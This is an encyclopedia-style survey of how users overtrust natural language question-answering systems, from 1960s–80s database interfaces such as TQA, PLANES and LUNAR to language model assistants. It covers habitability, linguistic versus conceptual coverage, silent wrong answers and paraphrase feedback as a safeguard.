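# User overtrust in natural language interfaces, from early database systems to language model assistants

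## How plain-language question answering works and what overtrust means

A natural language interface is a program that takes questions or commands in ordinary language instead of a formal language or menus. Researchers were building them for databases by the early 1960s, and the language model assistants people now use every day are also natural language interfaces. Unlike a menu, an empty text box does not show users what the program can do, and a wrong answer in fluent English looks much like a right one. Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's actual abilities. It leads people to ask for things the system cannot handle and, more seriously, to act on false answers.

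### A table, a query and a question

Most early interfaces answered questions from a database that stored its data in tables. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) uses the example of a small company with one table for employees and another for departments.

| employee | department | phone |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | sales | 2317 |
| Richardson | accounting | 2554 |

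| department | manager | city |
|---|---|---|
| sales | Ferguson | London |
| accounting | Richardson | Bristol |

Finding Thompson's manager takes both tables: one gives Thompson's department, the other gives the manager of that department. A formal query language is an artificial language with fixed rules for asking a database for data. In SQL, the best-known of them, the request could look like this:

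```
SELECT manager
FROM employees, departments
WHERE employees.department = departments.department
AND employee = 'Thompson'
```

The FROM line names the tables. The WHERE line pairs rows that share a department, and the last line keeps only the pair that includes Thompson. The answer is Ferguson. Such languages are hard for non-specialists to learn, but, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out, their limits are clear because manuals document the syntax and any query that obeys it gets an answer.

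An ordinary question can differ greatly from the query that answers it. In *Natural language interfaces to databases*, Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990) give the example "Who teaches Smith mathematics?" No table in their imaginary university database records who teaches whom. The query has to link lecturers to courses and courses to students, and something has to supply the fact that mathematics here means two courses, Basic Maths and Algebra. They thought the main attraction of ordinary language was that it could hide this structure from users, which mattered more than sparing them the syntax of SQL.

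### From words to addresses

The Transformational Question Answering system, or TQA, was an IBM research program that the planning department of White Plains, New York, used in 1978 and 1979. Its database held a record for each of the city's roughly 10,000 parcels of land. During the 1974 gasoline shortage, staff had searched those records by hand for gas stations so that police could direct traffic there. *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* (Damerau, 1981) shows every stage of a very similar search by TQA, for the question "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?"

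TQA first split the sentence into words and looked them up in its lexicon, a stored dictionary. The lexicon treated "gas station" and "traffic zone" as single units and replaced some synonyms with a standard word, so "car" and "automobile" both became "auto". Rules for neighbouring words then joined "579" to "traffic zone" to make a name.

The system then parsed the sentence, analyzing its grammar, and produced two candidate trees. The phrase "in traffic zone 579" modified "the gas stations" in the first tree and the whole sentence in the second. The system used further grammar rules to look for a deeper structure beneath each tree, and found one only for the first. That structure contained the idea "located" twice, because the stations are located at some place and are also located in zone 579.

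The database had no column called "located". A few rules written for this database turned one "located" into ADDRESS and the other into TRAFFIC ZONE, while "gas station" became land use code 553. TQA then built a logical form, an exact statement of what to retrieve. In plain English, it was "find every address that belongs to at least one parcel in traffic zone 579 with land use code 553". The database program fetched the matching parcels, then their addresses, and the screen showed five addresses, one on South Lexington Avenue and four on West Post Road.

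A question could fail at several points. If a word was missing from the lexicon, TQA displayed it and let the user change it or start again. If the grammar rules found no usable structure, processing stopped. Both were visible failures, because the user could see that something had gone wrong. The reply "NOTHING IN THE DATA BASE" was harder to interpret. Damerau lists a faulty parse, a wrong logical form and a programming mistake among its possible causes, along with data that really were missing. Users also tended to copy the wording TQA printed, and some typed "Gas Station" with capitals. TQA treated capitalised words as proper names, so it searched for a property owner called Gas Station and found none. Most "nothing" replies in White Plains were true, but this one was a silent error, meaning a wrong answer that looks like a right one.

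Builders of the period put some trust in a safeguard: having programs reject questions they could not handle. According to Green, Wolf and colleagues, in *BASEBALL*, their early program for questions about baseball results usually did this, and the questioner could then rephrase. Waltz, Finin and colleagues made a stronger claim in *The PLANES System*. Their program answered questions about Navy aircraft, and they argued that this subject had so few ambiguous words that any interpretation the program found was very likely correct. They reported no test of this claim, and in May 1976 they expected PLANES to answer no more than about a quarter of a novice's questions.

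A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It composes a reply piece by piece and has no grammar for rejecting questions, so it produces some continuation for any string of words. Many products connect such a model to a database and have it write the SQL, a task known as text-to-SQL. The database will reject a query with broken syntax or a nonexistent column, but it will run any valid query, including one that answers a different question from the one the user had in mind. A model can also reply that it does not know, but it composes that reply like any other and does not base it on a failed parse. Training makes such replies more or less likely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists models' inability to give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty among the conditions that foster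 misplaced reliance.

### Sixty years of systems

BASEBALL (1961) read questions from punched cards and covered one season of American League games. LUNAR, demonstrated in 1971, let geologists ask about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes it in detail. PLANES (1976) printed its interpretation of a question before answering, an early case of paraphrase feedback, which is a restatement the user can check. *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data* (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978) presented LADDER, which converted questions into calls to several databases at distant sites on a network. By then, TQA was running in White Plains, and IBM's scientific centre in Heidelberg was working on USL, another interface to relational databases. *The Meaning of OF and HAVE in the USL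 System* (Zoeppritz, 1981) describes USL.

INTELLECT brought the idea to market. According to *Experience with INTELLECT*, its prototype, ROBOT, dated from 1975 and the product had been on sale since 1981. In the NASA report *An Overview of Computer-Based Natural Language Processing*, Gevarter (1983) thought the technology's commercial future was bright. In 1985 the consultancy Ovum expected natural language to be a standard option in database software by 1987, but this did not happen. A decade after that forecast, Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still treated these interfaces as research projects or as something exotic, and attributed much of this to the success of forms and graphical screens.

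Natural language interfaces reached a mass public through voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which spread during the 2010s. The McGovern Foundation's *April 4, 1973* places these in the same line of work as LUNAR. Language model assistants followed with ChatGPT in late 2022. Users of LUNAR could work out that it covered moon rocks, but a general assistant has no similarly clear limit to help users judge what it can answer.

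### Coverage, correctness, trust and reliance

Coverage is the set of requests a system can handle, and it has two parts. Linguistic coverage is the range of wordings the system can interpret for things it is able to do. TQA, for instance, could not deal with personal pronouns or with "each", however simple the fact the user wanted. Conceptual coverage is the range of things a user can ask about or order, in any wording. TQA's files held nothing on people who owned no property in White Plains, and no rephrasing could change that. (How easily users can stay within the language a system accepts, while still saying what they need to say, goes by the name of habitability.)

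A system's test score can depend heavily on which kind of coverage the test measures. Woods reports that in LUNAR's 1971 demonstration, the program understood and correctly answered 78% of the questions, and another 12% failed because of trivial clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary. Users received no instructions on how to phrase their questions. But every question concerned something the database contained, and the test left out comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet process. The 78% therefore mainly measures linguistic coverage and gives little idea of how often a geologist would have asked for something LUNAR did not hold.

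An answer is correct when it is true and answers the question the user meant. If a user asks about gas stations and the system searches without error for a landowner named "Gas Station", the result is true but doesn't answer the user's question.

Researchers measure trust and reliance differently. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system produces. Trust influences reliance, especially when a machine is too complicated to understand fully, but so do other factors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* mentions saving time and reducing workload. Someone in a hurry may act on an answer they half distrust, so researchers cannot use a questionnaire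 about trust in place of a record of what people did.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance on AI advice as accepting it when it is wrong, and underreliance as rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See earlier called these two kinds of failure misuse and disuse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a broader definition of overreliance that also includes handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with chatbots, underreliance gets less attention but can do as much harm.

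The narrow definition judges each act by its result, so a user who checks an answer carefully but misses the mistake has over-relied. Accepting every answer unchecked doesn't count as over-reliance if the system happens to be right. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reserves the word "appropriate" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Users of a very accurate system can get good results without this skill by accepting everything. Trust calibration, or how closely a user's trust matches the system's actual reliability, is a looser standard, because a user can know that a system is right 19 times in 20 without being able to tell which answers are wrong.

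So people can misjudge both what a system can handle and whether a particular answer is right. The first mistake often begins with the fluency of the exchange. In *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, a survey of question-answering programs, Paris observed that users expect a program to answer as well as it seems to understand. Copestake and Sparck Jones quote a 1989 magazine article about a database product that supposedly "speaks English better than the average gas-station attendant", and note that the product did not speak at all. A person with such expectations will waste time on hopeless questions or give up on a system that could have helped, but each rejected question teaches them a little about what the system can handle. A person who misjudges an answer gets no such correction. The planner who believes that a traffic zone has no gas stations closes the terminal and sends the police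 elsewhere. Knowing a system's limits does not prevent this, because the mistake may come in answer to exactly the kind of question the system normally handles.

### The arithmetic of silent error

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*, and users notice a share *d* of its failures, either because the program visibly fails or because they spot the mistake themselves. Failures make up 1 − *a* of all questions, and users miss 1 − *d* of those. The share of questions that end in an unnoticed wrong answer is therefore

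(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

The figures in this example are invented. Two systems each receive 1,000 questions:

| | *a* = 0.70, *d* = 0.90 | *a* = 0.95, *d* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 950 |
| Failures | 300 | 50 |
| Failures users notice | 270 | 5 |
| Wrong answers unnoticed | 30 | 45 |

The more accurate system gives a sixth as many wrong answers, but users miss 45 of them, compared with 30 from the other system. It is still the better tool for most purposes because it gives 250 more right answers. If users accept every answer they see no fault in, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is nearly the same for both systems, at 4.5% (45 of 995) for the more accurate one and 4.1% (30 of 730) for the other. To reduce the 45 to 30, users would have to notice 40% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, or accuracy would have to rise to about 96.7%.

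Part of the drop in *d* requires no change in the user. Suppose 255 of the less accurate system's 300 failures are visible and 45 are silent, and a reasonably alert user catches a third of the silent ones. That user notices 255 + 15 = 270 failures, which gives the 0.90 in the table, and misses 30. If all 50 of the more accurate system's failures are silent, the same user, just as alert, catches about 17 and misses about 33, which is more than with the less accurate system. Only the increase from 33 to 45 missed failures comes from people checking less.

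The formula gives every error the same weight, so a wrong street number counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. A set of questions with known answers is enough to estimate *a*, but estimating *d* requires people working on questions they don't already know the answers to, and someone else who knows when the system was wrong.

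## Why users cannot tell what a system will understand

Every early interface handled only part of English, and builders usually responded to a rejected question by adding more rules. William Watt, in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (1965), argued that partial coverage causes a separate problem for users, who have no good way of knowing which part of English the program covers. Watt was writing one of these partial grammars, which he called microgrammars, at the US National Bureau of Standards. Users of a microgrammar can write in their own language, but the program accepts only some of its sentences, and nobody can give them a list of which ones.

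### Two archaeologists

Watt's main illustration is a conversation between an American archaeologist and a French colleague who, the American has heard, knows enough English to talk about archaeology. The American tries a simple sentence, finds that the Frenchman understands it, and tries another like it. Watt called this "rough extrapolation" because the American expects a sentence to work if it resembles one that already has.

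In the example, the American sums up his views on the Maya and the Toltecs. He begins with "Teotihuacan strongly influenced the Guatemalan highlands." Four sentences later he says, "Whether or not this coincidence was meaningful, is open to question." No sentence would strike a native speaker as much harder than the one before, but the Frenchman may be unable to parse the last one, and the American then has to rephrase it more simply. Watt doubted that the American could ever stop exceeding his colleague's English unless he simplified his own so much that he could hardly tell him anything.

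The Frenchman has less trouble. He also extrapolates, both from French and from the English he knows, but he is usually aware that he is making up phrases in a foreign language. Watt compared him to someone writing in ALGOL, a programming language of the period, who knows that an expression invented by analogy may not be legal. A person typing English to a computer has no such warning, because every sentence that comes to mind is good English. Watt argued that people can more easily avoid inventing unfamiliar expressions than avoid using familiar ones. If so, it is harder to stay within a portion of English than within an artificial language, even one that would take weeks to learn.

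Watt made the comparison cautiously, since ALGOL programmers make plenty of mistakes too. Franz Alt had made a similar point in 1958 about Basic English, a version of English with a small permitted vocabulary. English speakers struggle with it because they keep using forbidden words. Watt thought forbidden sentence structures were the bigger obstacle, because a builder can add words to a grammar much more easily than structures. Both claims were plausible but untested as far as Watt knew, though he thought an experiment would be easy to devise.

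### From a neuron to a zeppelin

Watt took one question that a microgrammar might accept, "Is a neuron here?", and listed others that a user might try next, to show where users would go outside the grammar. These included syntactic extrapolations, which change the construction but roughly keep the meaning, and lexical extrapolations, which swap a word.

| Extrapolation | What the user might try |
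|---|---|
| Syntactic, close | "Is there a neuron here?" |
| Syntactic, loose | "Are there any neurons here?"; "Do there happen to be any neurons here?"; "Can you find any neurons here?"; "Do you see anything in the way of a neuron here?" |
| Lexical, close | "Is an astrocyte here?" |
| Lexical, loose | "Is a cell here?"; "Is a larynx here?"; "Is a gizzard here?"; "Is a zeppelin here?" |

Anyone who can ask about neurons will expect to be able to ask about astrocytes, which are also brain cells. Watt did not expect users to ask about anything as unrelated as a zeppelin. He assumed they would be at a computer console to discuss a particular field, would have been told that the machine knew only a little English, and would therefore type short, sober questions. A neuropathologist probably wouldn't ask about a larynx, though a general practitioner might.

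Watt wanted builders to design grammars from the start to accept close variants of any sentence they accept. A grammar that accepts "Is a neuron here?" should also accept versions that use "there is", the plural, or "astrocyte" or "cell" in place of "neuron", as well as combinations of these changes, such as "Are there any astrocytes here?" He called this property "extrapolative symmetry". He also considered having a linguist sit with the user and extend the grammar whenever it failed, but he found this dull and impractical. He thought a program that did the linguist's job would be extremely challenging to write.

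Watt saw a difficulty in the plan. Each sentence added to the grammar gives users something new to extrapolate from. The approach works only if most extrapolations eventually lead back to sentences the grammar already accepts, and he had no evidence on whether they do. He wrote that microgrammars would end up as "curiosities" if nobody could solve the problem.

Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, gave the standard definition of habitability as the ease of staying within the language a system accepts. He argued that the set of all English sentences appropriate to any interesting subject is impossibly large. The set also has to match what people actually type, which is less tidy than grammar-book sentences and gets part of its meaning from the situation. A designer therefore has to cut the set drastically while keeping it habitable. Hone and Baber (2001), in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based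 interaction with computers*, describe the two extremes in Watt's paper. A minimally habitable system accepts one wording for each meaning, and a fully habitable system accepts every wording.

A grammar can cover most wordings of each part of a question and still reject many whole questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has five parts and users can word each part in four ways, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. A grammar that covers three of the four wordings for each part accepts 3⁵ = 243 versions, or 24%. Users choose some wordings more often than others, so the share of questions accepted could be higher. If the covered wordings account for 90% of users' choices for each part, and the choices are independent, the grammar accepts 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of questions and rejects the other 41%.

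Furnas and colleagues (1987), whose work Hone and Baber summarise, found that people chose such different words for the same thing that a system accepting only one name for each object or action would fail 80 to 90% of the time.

### Wording and subject matter

The distinction between linguistic and conceptual coverage comes from Harry Tennant, who evaluated PLANES, the program for questions about Navy aircraft, at the university that built it. *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (Tennant, 1980) illustrates the distinction with a single aircraft. A system needs linguistic coverage to interpret "plane 3", "the Skyhawk", "it" and "the repaired one" as the same plane, and conceptual coverage to represent a plane at all.

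Tennant also defined completeness as coverage measured against what a particular set of users wants to ask and how they ask it. A program that is nearly complete for one office can therefore be nearly useless to another. In an earlier paper, *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers* (1979), Tennant reported tests of two systems and concluded that builders needed to extend conceptual coverage to meet users' expectations.

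Users should reword a question when the system fails to understand its phrasing, and give up when the system does not cover its subject. But as Tennant explained, a program that cannot answer a question generally cannot represent its meaning either. It therefore treats every failure as a problem of phrasing and prints something like "would you please rephrase your query". This message misleads users when the problem is the subject, and it keeps them from learning the system's limits. RENDEZVOUS, another database interface of the 1970s, partly addressed this with a list of words that marked a question as out of range. Its database covered parts and suppliers, so the list included "manager". The list could help only with subjects its builders had anticipated.

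It is not always clear whether a system fails because of a request's wording or its subject. PLANES could not process "Can I see that data again, please?" Tennant counted this as a conceptual failure because the program had no representation of the conversation or of what it had displayed. In *Evaluating Natural Language Systems*, Read, Quilici and colleagues considered the distinction useful but declined to draw it firmly. They argued that there is no clear boundary between references to earlier parts of a conversation and pronouns or unfinished sentences, which are plainly matters of language.

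### Closure and a guessing exercise

If a system accepts one sentence, people expect it to accept others that mean the same. Tennant called this property closure, a term he took from William Woods, the builder of LUNAR. In his example, a system that can answer "How many parts did Jones buy from Smith in 1973" should also be able to answer the question when "In 1973" comes first, or when it is reworded to ask how many parts Smith sold to Jones. The idea is close to Watt's extrapolative symmetry. Tennant added that people often remember what a sentence meant after forgetting its exact words, so a user who succeeded yesterday may well word the same question differently today.

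He distinguished operational closure, which users encounter, from implementational closure, which builders design. A program has operational closure if it currently accepts such sets of sentences, which user tests can show. It has implementational closure if the same flexibility extends automatically to new words and subjects, which only a study of its internal workings can show.

LADDER, the Navy interface to several databases, had gaps of this kind. It accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu", where PECOS is a ship, but failed if the user left out "the" before "distance" or put Honolulu before PECOS.

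Tennant printed a dozen requests to PLANES, said the program had interpreted five correctly and seven incorrectly, and invited readers to work out which were which. The table pairs the five successes with five of the failures. NOR hours are hours when a plane was not operationally ready.

| Interpreted correctly | Interpreted incorrectly | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| "How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73" | "How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR" | The words of a noun phrase had to stand together |
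| "What types of aircraft are there" | "What planes do you know about" | The builders had stored a ready-made reply for one and not the other |
| "Let my favorite plane mean plane 7" | "Now I want to talk about A7's" | With a few exceptions, PLANES treated everything as a database query |
| "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970" | "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May" | PLANES took "perform" to refer to maintenance |
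| "Give me the NOR hours and number of flights for planes 2,3,4" | "Give me the NOR hours for plane 3 for March 2 and 3, 1973" | PLANES could represent a list of planes but not a list of dates |

A sixth failure occurred because the builders had forgotten to enter the phrase "hours of NOR", which they could have added with little effort.

Some of these causes are trivial and others are fundamental to the program's design, but a user could not infer any of them from the questions. For example, the rule about "perform" followed from a sensible decision to give general words their most common meaning in this subject, and it worked until someone asked about flights.

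The exercise shows that a question very similar to an accepted one can fail for reasons the user cannot see, but it doesn't show how often real users would encounter such failures. Tennant knew the program from the inside and picked the failures, while the five successes had already appeared in a published description of PLANES. He gave no figures for how well readers guessed. He anticipated the complaint that such tests are "linguistic sharpshooting", because only the sentences that users actually type matter. He agreed that a system was good enough if its users could get what they asked for, but replied that nobody had yet demonstrated such a system.

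### Four domains, and two more for speech

Ogden and Bernick (1997) divided the problem more finely, into four domains in which users have to stay within a system's limits. *Revisiting Habitability in Conversational Systems*, a review by Kocaballi, Coiera and Berkovsky (2020), summarises them. The examples below are invented and concern a land-records system like the one in White Plains.

| Domain | What it concerns | A request that fails |
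|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The objects and actions the system covers | "What does gasoline cost in zone 579?" The files hold no prices. |
| Functional | What users can express directly | "Which gas station has the largest lot?" The files hold lot sizes, but the program cannot pick out the largest, so the user must list them all and compare. |
| Syntactic | The paraphrases the system accepts | "Zone 579 has which gas stations?" The program accepts only "Which gas stations are in zone 579?" |
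| Lexical | The system's vocabulary | "Where are the filling stations?" The lexicon has only "gas station". |

One request can exceed several of a system's limits at once. A user who asks "What do the filling stations in zone 579 charge?" may eventually try "gas stations", which the system recognizes, and still get no answer because the files have no prices. Having seen only failures, the user cannot tell that the new word was an improvement.

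Hone and Baber adapted this scheme to speech. They kept the syntactic and lexical levels, classed the choice of services on offer as semantic constraint, and added two levels. Dialogue constraint limits what a user can say at a particular moment, such as just after the machine asks a question. Recognition constraint covers accents, pauses, background noise and anything else that can make a permitted phrase fail. Recognition constraint makes learning by trial much harder, because a failure no longer shows that the phrase is not permitted. It also complicates Watt's remedy. Each added synonym is another word the recogniser can confuse with others, so a system that accepts only "zero" can work better than one that also accepts "oh" and "nought".

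In their first experiment, Hone and Baber gave users about as much help as a designer could. Twenty-two people spoke to a mock cash machine that accepted only 14 words and short phrases, and the screen displayed the ones available at each step. Everyone had already spoken each item at least three times to train the recogniser. Hone and Baber expected users to have no trouble staying within the permitted language, but 15 of the 22 said something the machine could not accept.

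Watt's account fits some of the errors well. Three people added "pounds" to an amount of money, and two said "statement" where the screen showed "order statement". But four people asked for cash on a screen where the only options were "service" and "quit". They asked directly for what they wanted, while the machine required them to go through a menu first. They knew the vocabulary and were not extrapolating from a similar phrase, so a theory about the similarity of sentences does not explain their error. People also say things a system does not accept when its steps do not match their own goals.

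The trial was small, the recogniser was primitive, and other participants were queuing behind the speaker, but it does show that displaying the permitted words is not enough. It did not test Watt's claim about ALGOL, because nobody in it used an artificial language. In the second experiment, on telephone banking, one version read out a menu of words and the other asked an open question such as "what service do you require?" People made fewer errors with the spoken menu and rated it easier to use.

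### Can practice solve the problem?

Watt dismissed learning by trial and error as "painful" and practically endless. But Trost and colleagues (1987), whom Kocaballi and colleagues quote, held that users of a predictable system could learn very quickly which types of query it accepts. Tennant accepted that anyone who uses a system heavily will adapt to it. The makers of the REL system built it on this assumption, for a single long-term user who would extend its language to suit the work.

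Users do not always adapt, though. One man who tried an earlier program of Tennant's was so attached to the phrase "deal with", which the program did not know, that he kept using it despite repeated requests to paraphrase. *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, by Thompson, Ross and colleagues, reports that users in the PLANES tests failed to adapt and became too pessimistic, avoiding complex questions that the program could often have handled.

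The two views are compatible if some systems' limits follow a rule that users can discover and other systems' limits do not. Users can learn from a couple of failures that a system does not accept pronouns, though they are unlikely to work out that a program can represent several planes but not several dates. Thompson and colleagues thought the usual way of improving interfaces, collecting failed questions and adding rules for each, made matters worse because it left coverage spotty and harder to generalise about. They replaced free typing with menus from which users built a sentence. The menus offered only the words that could legally come next, so users could not compose a question the system was unable to process.

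How much practice helps must also depend on the user. A planner who queries the same files every morning has time to learn their quirks, but most builders said they were designing for people who would use the system occasionally and without training. Field studies of people who used one interface for months give better evidence on this than the theory does.

### Rejected questions and wrong answers

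The theory of habitability predicts that when users stray outside the language a system accepts, it will reject their questions, often ones very similar to questions that worked. Users will also waste effort rewording requests that the system cannot handle in any wording, and may avoid requests that would have succeeded. The evidence in this section mostly supports these predictions, though much of it consists of selected examples.

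A user who asks for something a system cannot understand does not always find out. In 1965 it was fair to assume that the user would, because, as Watt noted, programs of the time rejected any sentence they could not analyze completely. He mentioned in passing that a program might instead analyze what it could and ignore the rest, much as a listener can get the gist of a sentence without following all of it. Such a program would reject fewer questions and seem more habitable. But if someone asked it for the gas stations in zone 579 that closed last year, and it ignored the last four words, it would list every gas station in the zone without any sign that it had ignored part of the question.

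Tennant observed that PLANES would try to turn a question beyond its coverage into a database query, and might return data that had little or nothing to do with it. His account of the guessing exercise does not record which of the seven failures a user would have noticed. A program that takes "perform" to mean maintenance could plausibly answer a question about flights with a count of repairs.

Let *h* be the share of questions that a system accepts, and *e* the share of accepted questions that it answers wrongly. The system then rejects 1 − *h* of all questions and answers *h* × *e* of them wrongly. With invented figures, raising *h* from 0.6 to 0.9 while *e* stays at 0.05 cuts rejections from 40% to 10% and raises wrong answers from 3% to 4.5%. Most users would welcome the change. If the newly accepted questions are harder than the old ones, *e* will rise as well. The theory of habitability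 deals with *h* but does not explain *e* or whether a user believes a wrong answer, which depends on what they already know and whether they check.

Watt's account of extrapolation suggests one way overtrust could grow. His archaeologist treats every success as a sign that similar sentences will be understood, and every blank look as a correction. If a user mistakes a wrong answer for a success, they extrapolate from it too, and nothing corrects them. This is an inference from Watt's account, and he never tested it. Researchers have since run experiments on how people generalise from one language model answer to others.

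A language model assistant is close to fully habitable by the 1968 definition, because it does not use a grammar to reject questions. Watt's archaeologist learned the system's limits from such rejections, which an assistant's users may not receive.

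## How wrong answers pass unnoticed, and the early safeguards

PLANES often answered a different question from the one the user had asked. In laboratory tests, Tennant found that it processed 29.1% of questions improperly and reported only 2.5% as uninterpretable. This was partly because the builders expected people to type in a hurry and leave out verbs and small words, so they designed the program to look for some interpretation of whatever it received. Tennant saw the danger that users who had not noticed an error in their own question might mistake the answer for the data they had meant to request.

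PLANES scanned a sentence from left to right for phrases it could turn into parts of a database query. In "How many A7's flew three or more catapult flights in May, 1971?" it would find a question word, a type of attack aircraft, a verb, a number of flights and a date. It kept the order of these phrases but almost none of the grammar that joined them. Tennant accepted that this was enough for many useful questions, but the method could change a question's meaning in several ways before the query reached the database.

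### Words that disappeared

PLANES could skip words it did not recognise, on the assumption that they did not matter. When a user asked whether plane 4 had flown "only three missions" over five days in June 1973, the program ignored "only" and interpreted "three" as a malfunction code.

PLANES also ignored the word "each". "How many flights did each a7 have in May" asks for a separate figure for every A7, but PLANES would have returned a single total, because it had a rule for adding up the results of "how many" questions. The rule applied only to those questions, so if the user had asked for "the number of flights for each a7", PLANES would have listed one figure per plane, as requested, while still ignoring "each". A user who saw that list would have had good reason to think, wrongly, that PLANES could handle "each".

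A separate component of PLANES handled requests other than database queries, such as requests for definitions. It compared the start of a sentence with a list of stored phrases, but because of a programming mistake it never checked whether the sentence ended there. One input was "What type of malfunctions occurred on aircraft no. 4", followed by the dates of a week in June 1973. PLANES matched the opening words, ignored the aircraft number and the dates, and listed every malfunction code it had stored. When asked about "the time taken for flight" over five days, it gave the time of day.

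Nobody would mistake the time of day for a flight time. The list of codes is harder to recognize as wrong, because the question was about types of malfunction and the reply listed them. A user might be suspicious of the list's length, or conclude that aircraft no. 4 had had many types of malfunction.

### Details from the previous question

PLANES stored patterns of the parts of a complete query, such as an event, a plane and a period of time. If a question lacked a part, the program took it from the previous question. A user who had asked about flights in May 1971 and then typed "How many A7's had unscheduled maintenance?" would get the figure for May 1971.

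This is often what the user wants, since people leave out what they have just said. The same approach let a user follow a long question about one plane with just "Plane 50?" But someone who wanted the total for every year in the database would get a much smaller number.

A single answer could even mix two dates. Suppose a user who has been asking about April now asks for the NOR (not operationally ready) hours in May for all planes with more than 30 flight hours. PLANES processed the flight-hours condition as a separate question, found no date in it, and took April from the previous question. It would therefore have reported May's NOR hours for the planes that flew more than 30 hours in April. Tennant noted that April could be right in some conversations, but that otherwise "May" should probably cover both parts of the question.

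### Words with more than one meaning

The builders of PLANES had argued that their subject contained few ambiguous words, but "hours" was one. It could mean flight hours, NOR hours in general, or NOR hours for a particular reason such as waiting for a part. PLANES always took "hours" on its own to mean flight hours. That suits a question about how long plane 3 flew in August, but not one about how long it was NOR. Either answer would be a number of hours, so a user could not tell from its form which kind of hours it gave.

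Finin, Joshi and Webber write in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* (1986) that LUNAR took "rock" to mean basalt, a strict geological sense narrower than the everyday one.

A program can ask the user about an ambiguity only if it detects one. Copestake and Sparck Jones gave the example "Who takes the course on databases?", which could refer to the students or the lecturer. If the builders have stored only one meaning of "take", the program doesn't detect the ambiguity and returns names without asking. They warned that users may well be unable to tell from the results that the program has misinterpreted the question.

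### True answers that mislead

Some answers mislead even though the program has interpreted the question correctly. Suppose a university keeps this invented table of last term's results:

| student | major | course | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | French | Algebra | pass |
| Baker | French | Statistics | pass |
| Chen | History | Algebra | fail |

Suppose a tutor asks a database program, "Which French majors failed Logic?" The program looks for rows that contain French, Logic and fail, finds none, and replies "None". The answer is true, but nobody taught Logic last term, and a tutor who doesn't know that will conclude that the French majors passed it.

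In *Failures in Natural Language Systems* (1980), Mays called a statement a presumption of a question if it follows from every direct answer, or from all but one. "Adams failed Logic" and "Baker failed Logic" both imply that a French major took the course. "None" is the only direct answer that does not imply this, so it can be true even when the tutor's assumption is false.

*Turning Null Responses into Quality Responses* (Kao, 1986) gives a similar case. A user who believes that E is the failing grade asks, "Did anyone get a grade of E in CMPT 101 last semester?" The system replies "No" because E is not a valid grade there, even though someone did fail the course. Unless the user also asked directly whether anyone had failed, they would believe that everyone had passed. Kao wanted the system to point out that E is not a valid grade.

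Numbers can mislead in the same way. When asked how many flight hours planes 1 and 2 had in June, PLANES answered 27. Plane 1 had flown all 27 hours, and plane 2 had not flown at all. An earlier program of Tennant's, the Automatic Advisor, answered questions about engineering courses. It counted only one course that dealt with computers, because only one had the word "computers" in its list of topics. It missed another 15 or 20 that covered subjects such as computer graphics and computer architecture.

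### Restating the question

The usual safeguard against misreadings was paraphrase feedback, in which the user checks a restatement of the question before seeing an answer. Finin and colleagues show how this could expose a detail the program had carried over from an earlier question. A user asks for a report that Finin published in 1984, learns there is none, then asks, "What reports do you have by Joshi?" The program restates this as a request for reports by Joshi published in 1984. Without the restatement, the user might conclude that the collection had no Joshi reports from other years.

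PLANES produced its paraphrase from the finished database query, which left little room for new errors of interpretation after the user approved it. But the wording followed the structure of the query and included details of how the database stored its records. Users were not supposed to need this knowledge, and PLANES did not even accept questions that mentioned file names. Tennant suggested testing whether a system's paraphrases are in the same language as its users' questions by typing one back in, and PLANES could not interpret its own paraphrases.

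This safeguard seems not to have covered the component with the programming mistake. As Tennant describes it, a matched phrase triggered a reply directly, while the paraphrase came from a database query, so a user who received the full list of malfunction codes would probably have had no paraphrase to check.

Other builders produced the paraphrase at an earlier stage, from the grammatical analysis of the question. Kathleen McKeown did this for CO-OP, a database interface developed at the University of Pennsylvania. Her program put the questioner's assumptions first, so its paraphrase of a question about which division works on oceanography projects began "Assuming there are projects in oceanography". If the user had added "sponsored by NASA", the paraphrase showed whether the program had attached that phrase to the projects or to oceanography, by including either "those projects sponsored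 by NASA" or "that oceanography sponsored by NASA" in brackets.

These paraphrases were easier to read, but the program could still go wrong after producing one. Finin and colleagues pointed out that later steps might narrow a word's meaning or add a relationship that the user had not mentioned. A paraphrase of the final query reflects more of these steps, but that query is harder to put into ordinary English. Boguraev and Sparck Jones built a system that produced a paraphrase at each stage.

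Eva Mueckstein tried to make the later kind readable for TQA, the system in White Plains. Her program, QTRANS, translated the SQL into English, leaving out technical conditions such as those that join two tables. In one example, a user asked which parcels on Stevens Street in zone R5 were larger than 5,000 square feet. The QTRANS translation began "Find the account numbers and parcel areas for lots" and then gave the three conditions. The user could see that TQA identified parcels by account number and would also list their areas. Builders of text-to-SQL systems have since returned to restating queries.

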